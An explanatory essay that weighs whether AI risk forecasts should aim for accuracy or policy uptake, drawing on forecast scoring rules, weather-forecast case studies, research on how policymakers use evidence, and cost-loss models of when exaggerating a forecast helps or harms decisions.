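# Should AI risk forecasts aim for accuracy or for uptake by policymakers?

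## What do accuracy and uptake mean, and how can they conflict?

An AI risk forecast is an estimate of whether, when or how artificial intelligence will cause serious harm, or become capable enough for serious harm to be possible. Academics, research groups, AI companies and government panels publish such forecasts. Most forecasters want to be right, and most also want governments to act on their findings. The two aims are usually compatible, since officials have little reason to want a wrong forecast. They conflict when a forecaster suspects that officials will ignore an honest forecast but would act on a more certain or more frightening one.

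Policymakers see these forecasts in four main forms. The simplest is a probability. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a defined level of capability. The combined forecast from the same survey was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, with or without a probability. The best known is AI 2027, which a small group of forecasters published in April 2025. A written risk assessment is an evaluation of the evidence in prose, often without numbers, such as the International AI Safety Report, which a large panel of experts writes for governments.

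Uptake means any use of a forecast by people who make or advise on public policy, whether or not it changes a decision. It includes what scholars call instrumental use (settling a decision), conceptual use (changing how officials understand a problem) and symbolic use (backing a position they already hold).

### How forecasters measure accuracy

Philip Tetlock told a conference panel in June that good forecasting rests on calibration and resolution (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Tetlock is the University of Pennsylvania professor whose forecasting tournaments identified "superforecasters", people with a proven record of high accuracy. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. About 70% of the events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. Resolution is how well the probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not.

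A forecast can be well calibrated without being informative. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) gives the example of a predictor that ignores all the evidence and always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. It is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about any particular case. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared the American broadcaster's forecasts with what fell at 42 places over 14 months. For the same-day forecasts, the frequency of rain or snow was 18%. Someone who forecast 18% every morning would have been perfectly calibrated, but would not have helped anyone tell which days to carry an umbrella.

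The Brier score puts both properties into one number. It is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all the forecasts, and lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts, and JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of meteorologists, gives the formula. In words:

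Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

The uncertainty term depends only on the events, so the forecaster can't change it. It equals the score from always forecasting the base rate, and that score was 0.148 for Bickel and Kim's same-day data. The Weather Channel's forecasts scored 0.095, better by more than a third. Its low probabilities were poorly calibrated, but its forecasts separated wet days from dry ones well enough to make up for that.

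Under this scoring rule, a forecaster expects a worse score if she states a probability other than the one she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has a 60% chance and says 60%. Her score is 0.4² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't, so she expects a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she still believes 60% but says 90%, the two possible scores become 0.01 and 0.81, and her expected score rises to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse. In general, a forecaster who believes *p* and says *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on what she says, and it is zero only when she says what she believes.

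Statisticians call a score strictly proper if the true probabilities, and no others, give the best expected score (*Calibration in Context*, 2026). *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) finds the same idea in a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Murphy, who required that an assessor do best only by reporting true judgements.

Scoring of this kind needs numbers, and many experts avoid giving them. Tetlock told the same panel that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance, and that it protects the speaker whatever happens. He said prominent forecasters avoid numbers because at best they tie with everyone else, and more often they risk losing status.

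### Three ways for a forecast to be good

A forecast with a low Brier score may still not be useful. Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) distinguishes three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between the forecast and what happens. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions. A slanted forecast states a probability or confidence that departs from the forecaster's belief in order to influence the audience, so it fails on consistency by definition. The argument for slanting is that it can sometimes gain more value than it loses in quality.

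A forecast's value does not always match its quality. The JWGFVR guide gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but helps almost no one. In its opposite example, a computer model predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region, and the storms arrive but break out in different spots from those on the model's map. Most standard measures would rate that forecast as poor, yet a human forecaster could use it to write a very good public warning. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared a machine-learning weather model with a conventional one on several weather-dependent decisions. Better forecasts did not reliably lead to better decisions, and the ranking of the two models could change even between similar-looking tasks. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a set of tests for forecasts of dangerous weather,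 still describes quality and value as correlated, though neither guarantees the other.

A forecast can become inaccurate because it was useful. The forecasting textbook chapter *Why does forecasting fail?* describes a forecast that a pandemic will fill every intensive care bed. The government responds with a lockdown, and the beds stay free, so the forecast turns out to be wrong. Warnings about AI have the same problem whenever somebody heeds them. A conditional forecast, which estimates what will happen with and without a stated policy, avoids part of this problem, although only one of the two outcomes ever happens.

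A forecaster tempted to exaggerate faces a conflict between consistency and value, and weather forecasting again provides an example. Bickel and Kim found that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The statistician and journalist Nate Silver thought the channel had a motive, because people forgive a forecast of rain that turns out fine but curse the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic. Curry (2012), in *The weatherman is not a moron*, reproduces the passage, in which Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, says of an unbiased rain forecast that "we'd probably be in trouble". Bickel and Kim, who had worked closely with Rose to understand the channel's procedure, suggest that the procedure itself caused the bias. The channel's forecasters did not set the probabilities directly. They changed a verbal description such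 as "partly cloudy", and software then adjusted the numbers, apparently treating all probabilities below 30% as roughly the same "dry" forecast. Both accounts may be partly right. Whatever the cause, Bickel and Kim concluded that the public could take most forecasts of 40% and above at face value but had to correct the low ones.

The JWGFVR guide allows that it may be right to overstate a probability when missing the event would be serious enough, and gives fog at airports as its example. But forecast users can get the same protection without changing the forecast. The textbook chapter describes a healthcare provider that expects to administer 60,000 doses next month and keeps 70,000 in cold storage. The provider has decided to hold 10,000 extra doses, but its forecast remains 60,000. An airport can likewise prepare for a 10% chance of fog if being caught unprepared would be serious enough.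 This works only if the person who receives an honest forecast will act on it. Forecasters who doubt that are in the position that a climate scientist described in 1989.

### Schneider's double bind

Stephen Schneider told the magazine *Discover* that scientists face a "double ethical bind" when they speak in public. He said they owed people the whole truth, with all the doubts and caveats, but as human beings they also wanted a better world, which in this case meant reducing the risk of disastrous climate change. That required public support, which in turn required media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, along with simplified, dramatic statements and little mention of doubts. He thought no formula could solve this bind. Each scientist had to find the balance "between being effective and being honest", and he added, "I hope that means being both."

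The remark was quoted for years, usually only in part. In March 1996 Julian Simon, a well-known critic of environmental pessimism, wrote in the American Physical Society's newspaper that Schneider had said "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had not said this, and Simon told the editor so once the issue was in print. Schneider replied in the same newspaper with the full text. He added that even the genuine quotation almost always circulated without the phrase "double ethical bind" and without the last line, which made a complaint about soundbite journalism read as advice to exaggerate. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) still found thousands of copies missing both, all on blogs or in newspaper editorials.

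Schneider's remedies included metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and a range of publications, from short editorials to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. He also urged scientists to tell their audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific matters, while "what to do" is a choice about values. These remedies answer the charge of dishonesty, but they answer the charge of omission less well, because the full version of his quote still includes the line about making little mention of doubts, and an official who hears only the soundbite will not go on to read the book.

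### Four points at which a forecaster can seek uptake

A forecaster who wants officials to take notice can change which question they forecast, when and in what format they present the forecast, what they emphasize, or the estimate itself. Some of these changes reduce accuracy more than others.

A forecaster's first decision is which question to answer. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told the Harvard panel that researchers often start from the academic literature when they should start from "questions that policymakers actually care about". A legislator weighing a rule on AI and biology may need to know the chance that a model will help a novice make a known pathogen within two years, and have no use for the year in which machines surpass humans at everything. The legislator's question may be harder, so the forecaster's answers may have less resolution,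 and a forecaster who only asks about disasters will give a lopsided picture. But she can still report exactly what she believes about whichever question she picks.

A forecaster can also change a forecast's timing and format without saying anything she does not believe. She can publish before a budget vote instead of after it, cut eighty pages to two, or replace "a distinct possibility" with a number, which is easier to check and to use. Publishing earlier may mean relying on less evidence, and two pages leave less room for caveats.

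People disagree about what forecasts should emphasize, and the Red River flood of 1997 shows why. According to Silver's account, which Curry reproduces, the US National Weather Service predicted that the river would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could handle 52. Based on the errors in the service's past flood forecasts, there was about a 35% chance that the water would top the levees. The service stressed the 49-foot prediction and withheld the uncertainty. Its forecasters later told researchers that they did so because they feared the public would lose confidence in the forecast. The river reached 54 feet and damaged or destroyed more than three quarters of the city's homes. The National Academies judged that there was plenty of lead time, but found that the later forecasts, which rose from 50 to 54 feet between April 14 and April 18, came with some general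 words of warning and still no numerical measure of uncertainty.

Forty-nine feet was the Weather Service's honest central estimate, and Curry calls it a "terrific forecast", within 10% of the actual crest. Yet Grand Forks came away believing it was a good deal safer than the forecasters knew it to be. The case against choosing what to stress is that every statement can be true and the audience can still end up with a belief the forecaster does not share. A Brier score does not measure this, because it is calculated from the stated probability, whatever listeners understood. The case in favour is that some selection is unavoidable. No official reads every caveat, and a real 5% chance of catastrophe arguably belongs in the first paragraph ahead of the 95% chance of its absence. A reasonable test is whether officials would change their own estimate if they learned what the forecaster had left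 out. In Grand Forks they surely would have. Schneider's scary scenarios raise the same issue in reverse, because the omitted doubts would have made the danger look smaller.

Changing the estimate is the practice that Simon's invented line attributed to Schneider. It is the only one of the four practices that is certain to reduce accuracy by the forecaster's own expectation. A forecaster who habitually underrates a danger might happen to get closer to the truth by exaggerating it, but she can't expect to, because if she did, she would already believe the higher figure. If she reports *q* when she believes *p*, she adds (*q* − *p*)² to the Brier score she should expect given her belief.

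That penalty can be very small. Reporting a 60% risk as 90% adds 0.09, but reporting a 1% risk as 5%, a fivefold exaggeration, adds only 0.0016. A single outcome also can't reveal the exaggeration. If the 60% event happens, the forecaster who said 90% scores 0.01, while the honest one scores a worse 0.16. Since the exaggerator believes the event is 60% likely, she expects to get the better score six times in ten. Detecting the habit takes a long run of settled forecasts, which doesn't exist for AI catastrophes.

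## In what ways do policymakers use research?

A forecaster who shades an estimate to win over officials assumes that officials read estimates and act on them. Social scientists began testing a broader version of that assumption in the 1970s. By then the US government was funding a great deal of social research, but according to the National Academies, nobody was sure how valuable the results were, or to whom. In 1978 the Academies' working arm, the National Research Council, published a report on the problem, *Knowledge and Policy: The Uncertain Connection*.

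Scholars of research use rarely saw officials apply a particular study to a particular decision. Almost from the beginning, this made them doubt the common-sense account, in which an official who lacks information for a decision gets it from research and then decides. *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (National Research Council, 2012) sets out a fuller version of that account in five steps: officials identify a problem and state their goals, list every significant way of reaching them, predict the consequences of each, compare those consequences with the goals, and choose the closest match. An AI risk forecast would fit into the third step. Decades after the first doubts, however, officials still seldom applied particular studies to particular decisions. By one estimate that the Council quotes, evidence-based programmes received about $1.2 billion of the $670 billion that the US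 government budgeted for non-military discretionary programmes in 2011, or less than 0.2%.

The political scientist William Gormley, whom the National Research Council also quotes, compared the simple account, in which science goes straight into policy, to a hypodermic needle. He gave several reasons why this account is wrong. Research is only one of many influences on a policy, and studies accumulate and disagree. Someone has to judge whether a study applies to the decision being made. Other people condense and reinterpret the findings before officials see them. Officials who do use research more often use it to justify an opinion they already hold than to form a new one.

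### Two communities

In 1979 the social psychologist Nathan Caplan argued that researchers and policymakers live in two communities with different languages, values and rewards, and people still repeat his explanation. Researchers want a reliable account of the world, and they gain credit for adding complications. Policymakers want a workable response to a problem, and need something they can explain. According to the National Research Council, policymakers complain that researchers choose questions no official is facing, deliver the answers too late, write in technical language and sometimes look partisan. Researchers complain that officials don't spell out what they need to know, gain little by using science and don't take the time to understand it. Researchers also tend to speak in probabilities and policymakers in certainties, a difference that matters especially for forecasters.

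An early test went against Caplan's theory. In *Social scientists and decision makers look at the usefulness of mental health research*, Weiss and Weiss (1981) asked 155 decision makers and 100 social scientists what makes research useful for policy. The social scientists expected the officials to judge research differently, but the two groups judged it, and its connection to policy, in much the same ways. A single study in one field doesn't refute the theory, but it does cast doubt on the idea that officials ignore careful work because they can't appreciate it, which is a common excuse for giving them something cruder. The Council objects that the theory produces a long list of barriers without showing which matter most.

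Carol Weiss, who co-wrote that study, had already suggested that officials might be using research all along, but in a way scholars weren't looking for. In a 1977 article she wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Carrie Conaway, a former head of research for the Massachusetts education department, thinks this kind of use is probably far more common than direct use, but much harder to observe.

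### Weiss's seven models

Weiss developed the idea in a 1979 paper that distinguishes seven meanings of "using research". AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises them, with quotations.

In Weiss's knowledge-driven model, a discovery in basic research leads to applied research, then to development, and finally to application. Weiss thought that social science seldom works like this, because its findings are rarely authoritative enough to compel anyone and don't easily turn into technologies. She also thought officials were unlikely to be receptive until people agreed that a problem existed, politicians had taken it up, and the possible responses were reasonably clear. On that view, a forecast of an unfamiliar danger would have little effect at first, however good it was.

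The problem-solving model starts from a decision. Officials agree on a goal and look for research that will help them reach it. They might find a study that already exists, although people making decisions rarely have the relevant research to hand, or they might commission a new one. Weiss called hopes for this model "wildly optimistic". As AcaWiki reports, she listed what has to come together for it to work:

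- The decision is well defined, and particular people have the authority to make it.
- The issue depends at least partly on information, and someone has worked out what information is needed.
- The research fits the circumstances of the choice, and its findings are clear, well supported and powerful.
- The findings arrive while officials are still working on the issue.
- Officials understand the findings, which don't run against strong political interests.

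A forecaster controls perhaps half of the conditions on this list. She can choose a question that fits the decision, finish on time and write clearly, but she can't create a decision where none is pending or remove the political interests. She also can't honestly supply clear-cut findings when the evidence isn't clear-cut, so she may be tempted to slant the forecast. Slanting it would meet only that one condition, and the others could still go unmet.

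In the interactive model, researchers contribute what they know and believe alongside journalists, planners, politicians, interest groups and aides. Politicians may have to decide before the research is finished. In the political model, the sides have already formed and new evidence is unlikely to change their minds, so they use research to argue for the positions they already hold. Weiss did not regard this as simply an abuse. She pointed out that a finding with committed supporters has a better chance of affecting the outcome, and she wanted all sides to have access to the research, as a matter of fairness.

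The tactical model covers cases where the content of the research hardly matters. Agencies under attack can point to a study to deflect criticism, or associate themselves with well-known researchers for their prestige. They can also fund so much research that they gain a constituency of grateful academics who "rally to their defense" when Congress reviews their budgets (Weiss, quoted in AcaWiki).

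Weiss believed that most social research has its effect through enlightenment, in which officials absorb concepts and general ideas rather than specific findings. These ideas spread slowly through the educated public and change how people see an issue. The researcher need not share the officials' goals, or even know who they are. Weiss warned against assuming that truth will win without anyone making an effort, because bad generalisations spread as easily as good ones, and sensational results attract attention that more important work never gets. In a passage that the National Research Council quotes, she wrote that the process could come to resemble "endarkenment" as much as enlightenment.

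In her last model, research is one intellectual activity among others, subject to the same fashions as the rest of society. Policy concerns influence what scholars study and funders pay for, and scholars' ideas influence policy in return. If so, officials' attention to a type of forecast comes partly from the same fashion that led people to produce it, and forecasters should be slow to take credit for that attention.

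### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Weiss's seven models are too many for a questionnaire, and researchers soon settled on three types of use: instrumental, conceptual and symbolic. Karin Knorr asked in the title of a 1977 paper whether policymakers' use of social science was "symbolic or instrumental". Donald Pelz added conceptual use in 1978, and *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making* credits him with extending Weiss's scheme. Instrumental use corresponds roughly to Weiss's problem-solving model, conceptual use to her enlightenment model, and symbolic use to her political and tactical models together. Some scholars add imposed use, where a law or a manager requires officials to consult research.

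The National Research Council gives the American census as an example of instrumental use. The government counts each state's population, and a formula converts the counts into seats in Congress. A state can lose a seat because of a counting error. The Council describes such cases as exceptions. They depend on a rule, agreed in advance, for turning a finding into an action, and no government has such a rule for the probability of an AI disaster.

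The US Congress's work on childhood obesity is a good example of conceptual use. An analysis published by the William T. Grant Foundation found that members and staff routinely considered research alongside other evidence as they wrote and passed policies on the subject. They used both to understand the problem, its consequences and possible remedies. This went against the expectation that lawmakers would apply findings directly.

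Symbolic use is easiest to see when the research turns out to be wrong. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with public debt above 90% of GDP had much lower growth. Paul Ryan, then chairman of the House Budget Committee, cited the finding in his 2013 budget plan to support spending cuts that his party already wanted. That spring three economists at the University of Massachusetts found a spreadsheet error and other problems in the paper. They calculated that average growth in the high-debt group was 2.2% a year, not the −0.1% that Reinhart and Rogoff had reported. Ryan proposed large cuts again the following year because he had other reasons for wanting them.

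Christina Boswell, a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh, divided symbolic use into two kinds in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), a book about immigration policy in Britain, Germany and the European Union. An organisation may use expertise to support a particular position, as Ryan did, which Boswell calls substantiating. Or it may use expertise to show that it is competent and deserves to make the decisions, which she calls legitimising. To substantiate a position, an agency needs research that supports it, and will publicise the conclusion. Legitimising requires respected researchers on the agency's staff or panels, but the agency may take little interest in what they find. Weiss's example of an agency borrowing a researcher's prestige is a case of legitimising.

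The difference between the two kinds of use matters to forecasters because it affects which forecast is chosen. An official looking for support will prefer the forecast most favourable to their position, while an agency looking for authority will prefer the forecaster with the best reputation. A good record of accuracy could help a forecaster's reputation even if nobody at the agency reads the forecast.

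### How common is each kind of use?

The first large survey to measure all three kinds of use drew answers from 833 Canadian government officials. Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004), in *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research*, concluded from it that all three play a significant role in government agencies at the same time, and found large differences between policy fields. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking*, add that the officials worked in provincial agencies, that the survey dates from 1998, and that 35% of those approached took part. Zardo and Collie (2015), in *Type, frequency and purpose of information used to inform public health policy*, indicate that conceptual use was the most common in this survey, followed by symbolic and then instrumental use.

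Amara and colleagues also looked for what predicts each kind of use. They found that a small number of factors explained all three, though in different ways. According to Purtle and colleagues, two of these factors were whether an agency set aside resources for using research and whether its officials had contact with researchers. Both were associated with every kind of use, including symbolic use. Forecasters who build relationships with officials may therefore get them to use their work more, without determining what officials use it for.

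Later surveys confirm that officials use research in all three ways, but the ranking varies between surveys. Zardo and Collie surveyed 372 staff at two injury-compensation agencies in the Australian state of Victoria. Only 39% had used academic research in the past year, while 93% had used their agency's internal data. Of those who had used academic research, half said their main purpose was conceptual, 30% said instrumental and 19% said symbolic. For internal data, instrumental use came first. Officials at these agencies seem to have used academic research mainly for general understanding, and internal data when they had to act.

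Purtle and colleagues asked 224 American state officials who worked on children's mental health how often they used research in each way at three stages of policymaking, then added up the answers on a scale from 3 to 15. Conceptual and symbolic use both scored 12.1 and instrumental use scored 12.0, which are statistically indistinguishable. Imposed use scored 8.0, and it was no higher in states whose laws required officials to use research evidence in mental health policy. Purtle's team also summarises a study by Williamson and colleagues, who interviewed health officials in Sydney about 131 policy documents and found that symbolic use was the most common.

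The studies probably disagree partly because they asked different questions. Zardo and Collie made people choose a main purpose, while Purtle and colleagues let them report frequent use of every kind. Three quarters of Purtle's officials said they frequently use research instrumentally, which doesn't fit easily with the older belief that such use is rare. *Revisiting interaction in knowledge translation* traces that belief to early work in the field. State mental health officials may be unusual, or people may overstate how often they use research. These officials also run programmes to which they can readily apply a study of what works, and a lawmaker considering AI has no equivalent.

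Purtle and colleagues found sharper differences in what predicted each use. Officials reported more conceptual and instrumental use when they saw fewer problems with how researchers presented their work, such as summaries without a usable message or a lack of contact with researchers. For symbolic use, the only significant predictor was the official's own skill at finding and interpreting research. Purtle's team find this logical, since people who are good at handling research are best placed to use it for persuasion. Forecasters have only weak evidence that clear presentation encourages conceptual and instrumental use without also encouraging symbolic use. The associations with presentation problems were similar, at −0.22 for conceptual and instrumental use and −0.14 for symbolic use, and the statistical models explained less than a fifth of the variation in any kind of use.

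### How researchers measure use

All of these results depend on people describing their own behaviour, which is inexpensive to study this way and is the only practical way to ask about changes in someone's thinking. But about two thirds of the people invited to the Canadian, Victorian and American surveys did not take part, and those who did may well have been the ones who cared about research. Officials may not want to admit, or may not know, that they look for studies to support what they have already decided. The National Research Council doubts that users can sharply distinguish between the ways they use knowledge.

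Survey questions about research use are often crude. *Looking for interaction*, a study of Dutch local health officials, notes that the Canadian survey had a single question for each kind of use, whereas the Dutch team wrote several. For instrumental use, they asked whether research had led to new policy actions and whether it had ended existing ones. For conceptual use, they asked about a better understanding of health problems in the region and in the municipality, and about new long-term ideas. Another problem, according to *Using conjoint analysis to develop a system of scoring policymakers' use of research*, is that many surveys ask about research use in general, or over periods as long as five years, rather than about a specific policy the official has just worked on.

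Counting citations doesn't rely on anyone's memory, since anyone can search laws, speeches and government reports for the name of a forecast. But a citation doesn't show why somebody included it. Symbolic use is likely to produce many citations, because its purpose is to show other people the source, while conceptual use may produce none, because an official who has absorbed an idea may no longer remember where it came from. A citation can also misreport its source. Purtle and colleagues, who specialise in this subject, cite Zardo and Collie as finding that 44.8% used academic research for instrumental purposes. The figure in Zardo and Collie's table is 30.3%, and 44.8% comes from the next column, which is about experience and advice.

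Document tracing is more thorough. Researchers collect the successive drafts, hearings and memos behind a policy and follow a piece of evidence through them. Yanovitzky and Weber's *A document analysis methodology for tracking and assessing use of research evidence* recommends the method because it doesn't disturb the people under study and can cover a long period, before or after the fact. If researchers choose the documents carefully, tracing can show how officials obtained, interpreted and used the research. But some agencies have too few documents to choose from. In Williamson and colleagues' *How was research engaged with and used in the development of 131 policy documents*, some agencies could submit the documents that showed their use of evidence at its best, while others struggled to find four, so the study compared some agencies' best work with the full range of others'. Tracing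 also misses conversations, which may well be how an AI forecast reaches a minister.

Field experiments get round self-report by recording what officials actually do, but they can usually test only one narrow action at a time.

### What each kind of use requires of a forecast

None of these studies was about AI forecasts. The table below, inferred from the three definitions, lists what would have to be true of a forecast for each kind of use to go well.

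| Kind of use | What the official takes from the forecast | What has to be right | Likely sign of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | A number to act on | The probability, when it is near the decision threshold | A decision that would otherwise have gone the other way |
| Conceptual | An idea of how harm could happen | The mechanism, and the direction of the trend | Different questions and options, often with no citation |
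| Symbolic | Support for a position, or an air of authority | Possibly nothing, if the source looks credible | Citations, with no change of position |

A decision threshold is the probability of harm above which acting is better than not acting, given the costs of each. A $1 billion safeguard that would certainly prevent a $20 billion loss is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 5%. If a forecaster believes the chance is 8% but tells an official it is 30%, the official will buy the safeguard, as she would have done anyway. If the forecaster believes the chance is 3% but says 8%, the official will also buy it, although by the forecaster's own estimate it prevents only $600 million of expected loss. Only the second exaggeration changes the decision, even though it is much smaller. In instrumental use, accuracy therefore matters a great deal near the threshold and less elsewhere,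 but forecasters seldom know where an official's threshold lies.

A forecast can be suitable for conceptual use even if its probability is quite inaccurate. Officials who come to believe that AI could help novices make pathogens will consider restricting access to certain models and screening DNA orders. Officials who believe that the main danger is a system acting against its developer's wishes will consider testing and human control. Whether the forecaster said 5% or 10% makes little difference to which measures they consider. But if she has the mechanism wrong, they will consider the wrong measures, and ideas of this kind can last for years after everyone has forgotten the forecast they came from. A slanted probability therefore does less damage here than a vivid story about the wrong danger. Weiss had a similar fear about sensational research.

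When officials use research symbolically, to support a decision they have already made, they gain nothing from a more accurate forecast and may prefer a less accurate one that is easier to quote. Citations can therefore mislead a forecaster about her influence. Suppose thirty legislators quote her estimate in speeches for a bill they were always going to support, while one budget analyst reads a rival forecast, never mentions it, and moves money into testing because of it. She has thirty citations and her rival has none, but only the rival's forecast changed a decision. If she then adjusts her next forecast to get quoted more, she will be tailoring it to symbolic use, which depends least on accuracy.

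A serious objection to this is that symbolic use can put an issue on the agenda. A legislator who quotes a forecast for purely partisan reasons still makes colleagues and reporters ask whether it's true. The National Research Council gives a similar answer to scientists, who often complain that politicians cite evidence only to confirm what they believe. It argues that opponents find an argument harder to ignore when it rests on evidence. They have to answer with evidence of their own, and over time this makes more room for science in the debate. Weiss's point about committed supporters leads to the same conclusion. Even research that a politician commissions instead of acting can be useful later, as was the expert report on frontier AI that California's governor requested after vetoing a safety bill in 2024.

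The objection is right that symbolic use can be worth having. It also means that the three kinds of use can follow one another. A forecast that starts as a talking point may later shape how officials understand the problem, and end up as a number in a cost estimate. This weakens the case for slanting. The legislator who first quotes the forecast may not care whether it is accurate, but the opponents whom the Council expects to respond will look for mistakes, and the analyst who later needs a number will have to rely on the one everybody has been quoting. Agenda-setting also gives a forecaster a better test of influence than citation counts. She can look at whether people who were not already on her side have begun to argue about the forecast, and whether any have changed their position.

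## In theory, when does slanting a forecast help or harm?

Meteorologists calculate an official's decision threshold with the cost-loss model. If protection costs C and harm without protection would cost L, protection is worth its price when the probability of harm times L is more than C, so the threshold is C/L. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) explains the model with a case in which C is a tenth of L, which makes the threshold 10%.

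Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 5%. If she tells an official 5%, he does nothing and expects to lose 5. If she tells him 20% instead, he pays 10 for protection against an expected loss that is still 5.

### One number for many officials

A forecast usually reaches many officials, and protection costs them different amounts. The table shows four officials who each stand to lose 100. The forecaster believes the risk is 5% but says 20%.

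| Cost of protection | Decision threshold | Choice after hearing 5% | Choice after hearing 20% | Expected loss from the exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | Protect | Protect | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | Do nothing | Protect | 5 |
| 18 | 18% | Do nothing | Protect | 13 |
| 40 | 40% | Do nothing | Do nothing | 0 |

The exaggeration changes decisions only where the threshold lies between 5% and 20%, and it makes all of those decisions worse. With the honest figure, all four officials make the better choice, and the forecaster doesn't need to know their costs. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) states the general result that if forecasts are fully calibrated, no rule for turning them into actions beats taking them at face value, whatever the user wants to achieve.

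That result covers people who care about average outcomes, but an official who mainly wants to avoid the worst doesn't need an inflated probability either. Simeone shows that such an official can take a range of outcomes that contains the truth with, say, 95% probability, and choose the action whose worst result within that range is least bad.

The damage from slanting is closely related to the Brier score. If officials' thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a forecaster who said *q* when she believed *p* would increase their expected loss by an average of L × (*q* − *p*)²/2, which is half the Brier penalty multiplied by the possible loss. Palmer and Richardson cite a 1966 result of Murphy's that a forecast's economic value, averaged over all thresholds, equals its Brier skill score, which measures how far it improves on the base rate. But thresholds for AI disasters probably aren't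 spread evenly. Safety tests cost far less than a catastrophe, so many thresholds may be a few per cent or lower. Reporting a 1% risk as 5% barely changes the expected Brier score, but it could reverse most of the decisions.

Replacing a probability with a flat prediction does similar harm. Palmer and Richardson compared probability forecasts of rain with single best-guess forecasts for Europe in the summer of 2014, both from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For users with high or low thresholds, the best guess was a worse guide than the base rate. The probabilities helped a much wider range of users.

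Slanting also makes forecasts harder to combine. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, show that two calibrated forecasters can reveal more together than either does alone. In a 90-day version of their example, the first forecaster gives a one-in-three chance of rain for days 1 to 60 and two in three after that. The second gives two in three for days 1 to 30 and one in three after that. If both are calibrated, it never rains on days 31 to 60, which neither forecast shows alone. Suppose the first forecaster raises her one-in-three figure to one in two. An official who combines the forecasts can then get conflicting answers for days 31 to 60. The forecasts for the first 60 days imply a one-in-three chance of rain, while those for the last 60 imply no rain.

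### When the official has the wrong threshold

So far the official's threshold has been the right one for everyone his decision affects. The case for slanting is strongest when that isn't true. Suppose harm would still cost society 100, but the official would bear only 40 of it, because the rest would fall on other countries or come after he leaves office. He still pays 10 for protection, so he acts only if the risk is above 10/40, or 25%, though society would benefit from protection at any risk above 10%. If the forecaster believes the risk is 15% and says so, the official does nothing, and society faces an expected loss of 15 that it could have avoided for 10. If she says 30%, he pays for protection, and society is better off by 5.

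The same exaggeration would help whenever the true figure lay between 10% and 25%. Above 25% it would be unnecessary, and below 10% it would lead the official to act when acting isn't worthwhile for society. To use it well, the forecaster has to decide for herself whether the official should act and, if so, choose a number that will make him act. The official then learns her view of the policy from the number, but very little about the risk.

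Economists have made this argument about climate change. *Information manipulation and climate agreements* models news media and environmental groups that exaggerate climate damage. In the model, exaggeration, once it happens, brings more countries into a climate agreement and raises global welfare. Judged in advance, its effect on participation and welfare could be positive or negative.

### Correcting for the listener's errors

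An official may also have the right threshold but misread the forecasts he hears. Suppose he acts at 10% but halves every figure that comes from an advocate. If he sees the forecaster as an advocate, and she believes the risk is 15% and says so, he takes it to be 7.5% and does nothing. If she says 30% instead, he takes it to be 15% and acts, so exaggerating gives him a more accurate idea of what she believes.

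Doubling a forecast to offset an official's habit of halving it works only while he keeps halving. If he learns that advocates double their figures, he will divide by four, and a forecaster who believes the risk is 15% will have to say 60%. In the next round she would need to say 120%, which is impossible. Forecasters who never exaggerated lose most, since he divides their figures too. Officials who take forecasts at face value will also hear the doubled number.

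People who have stopped responding because of past false alarms need a different correction. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) assigns dollar costs to Aesop's fable. Sending six villagers out for an hour at $10 each costs $60, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The costs break even at a 10% chance of a wolf, so the boy was right to raise the alarm at odds that low. But up to 90% of his alarms would then be false, and the villagers would stop coming. The paper's model therefore lets the response rate fall as false alarms increase. In its simplest version, when protection costs very little compared with the loss, the boy should wait until he is about 58% sure. For rare events and listeners who are very intolerant of false alarms, the adjustment saves less than 5%, because such listeners respond only to near-certain warnings, which are rare.

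In that model, the best way to correct for underreaction is to warn less often, the opposite of what a forecaster tempted to exaggerate would do. This correction applies only to yes-or-no warnings. Roulston and Smith conclude that forecasters who give probabilities "need not, and should not" depart from their best estimates.

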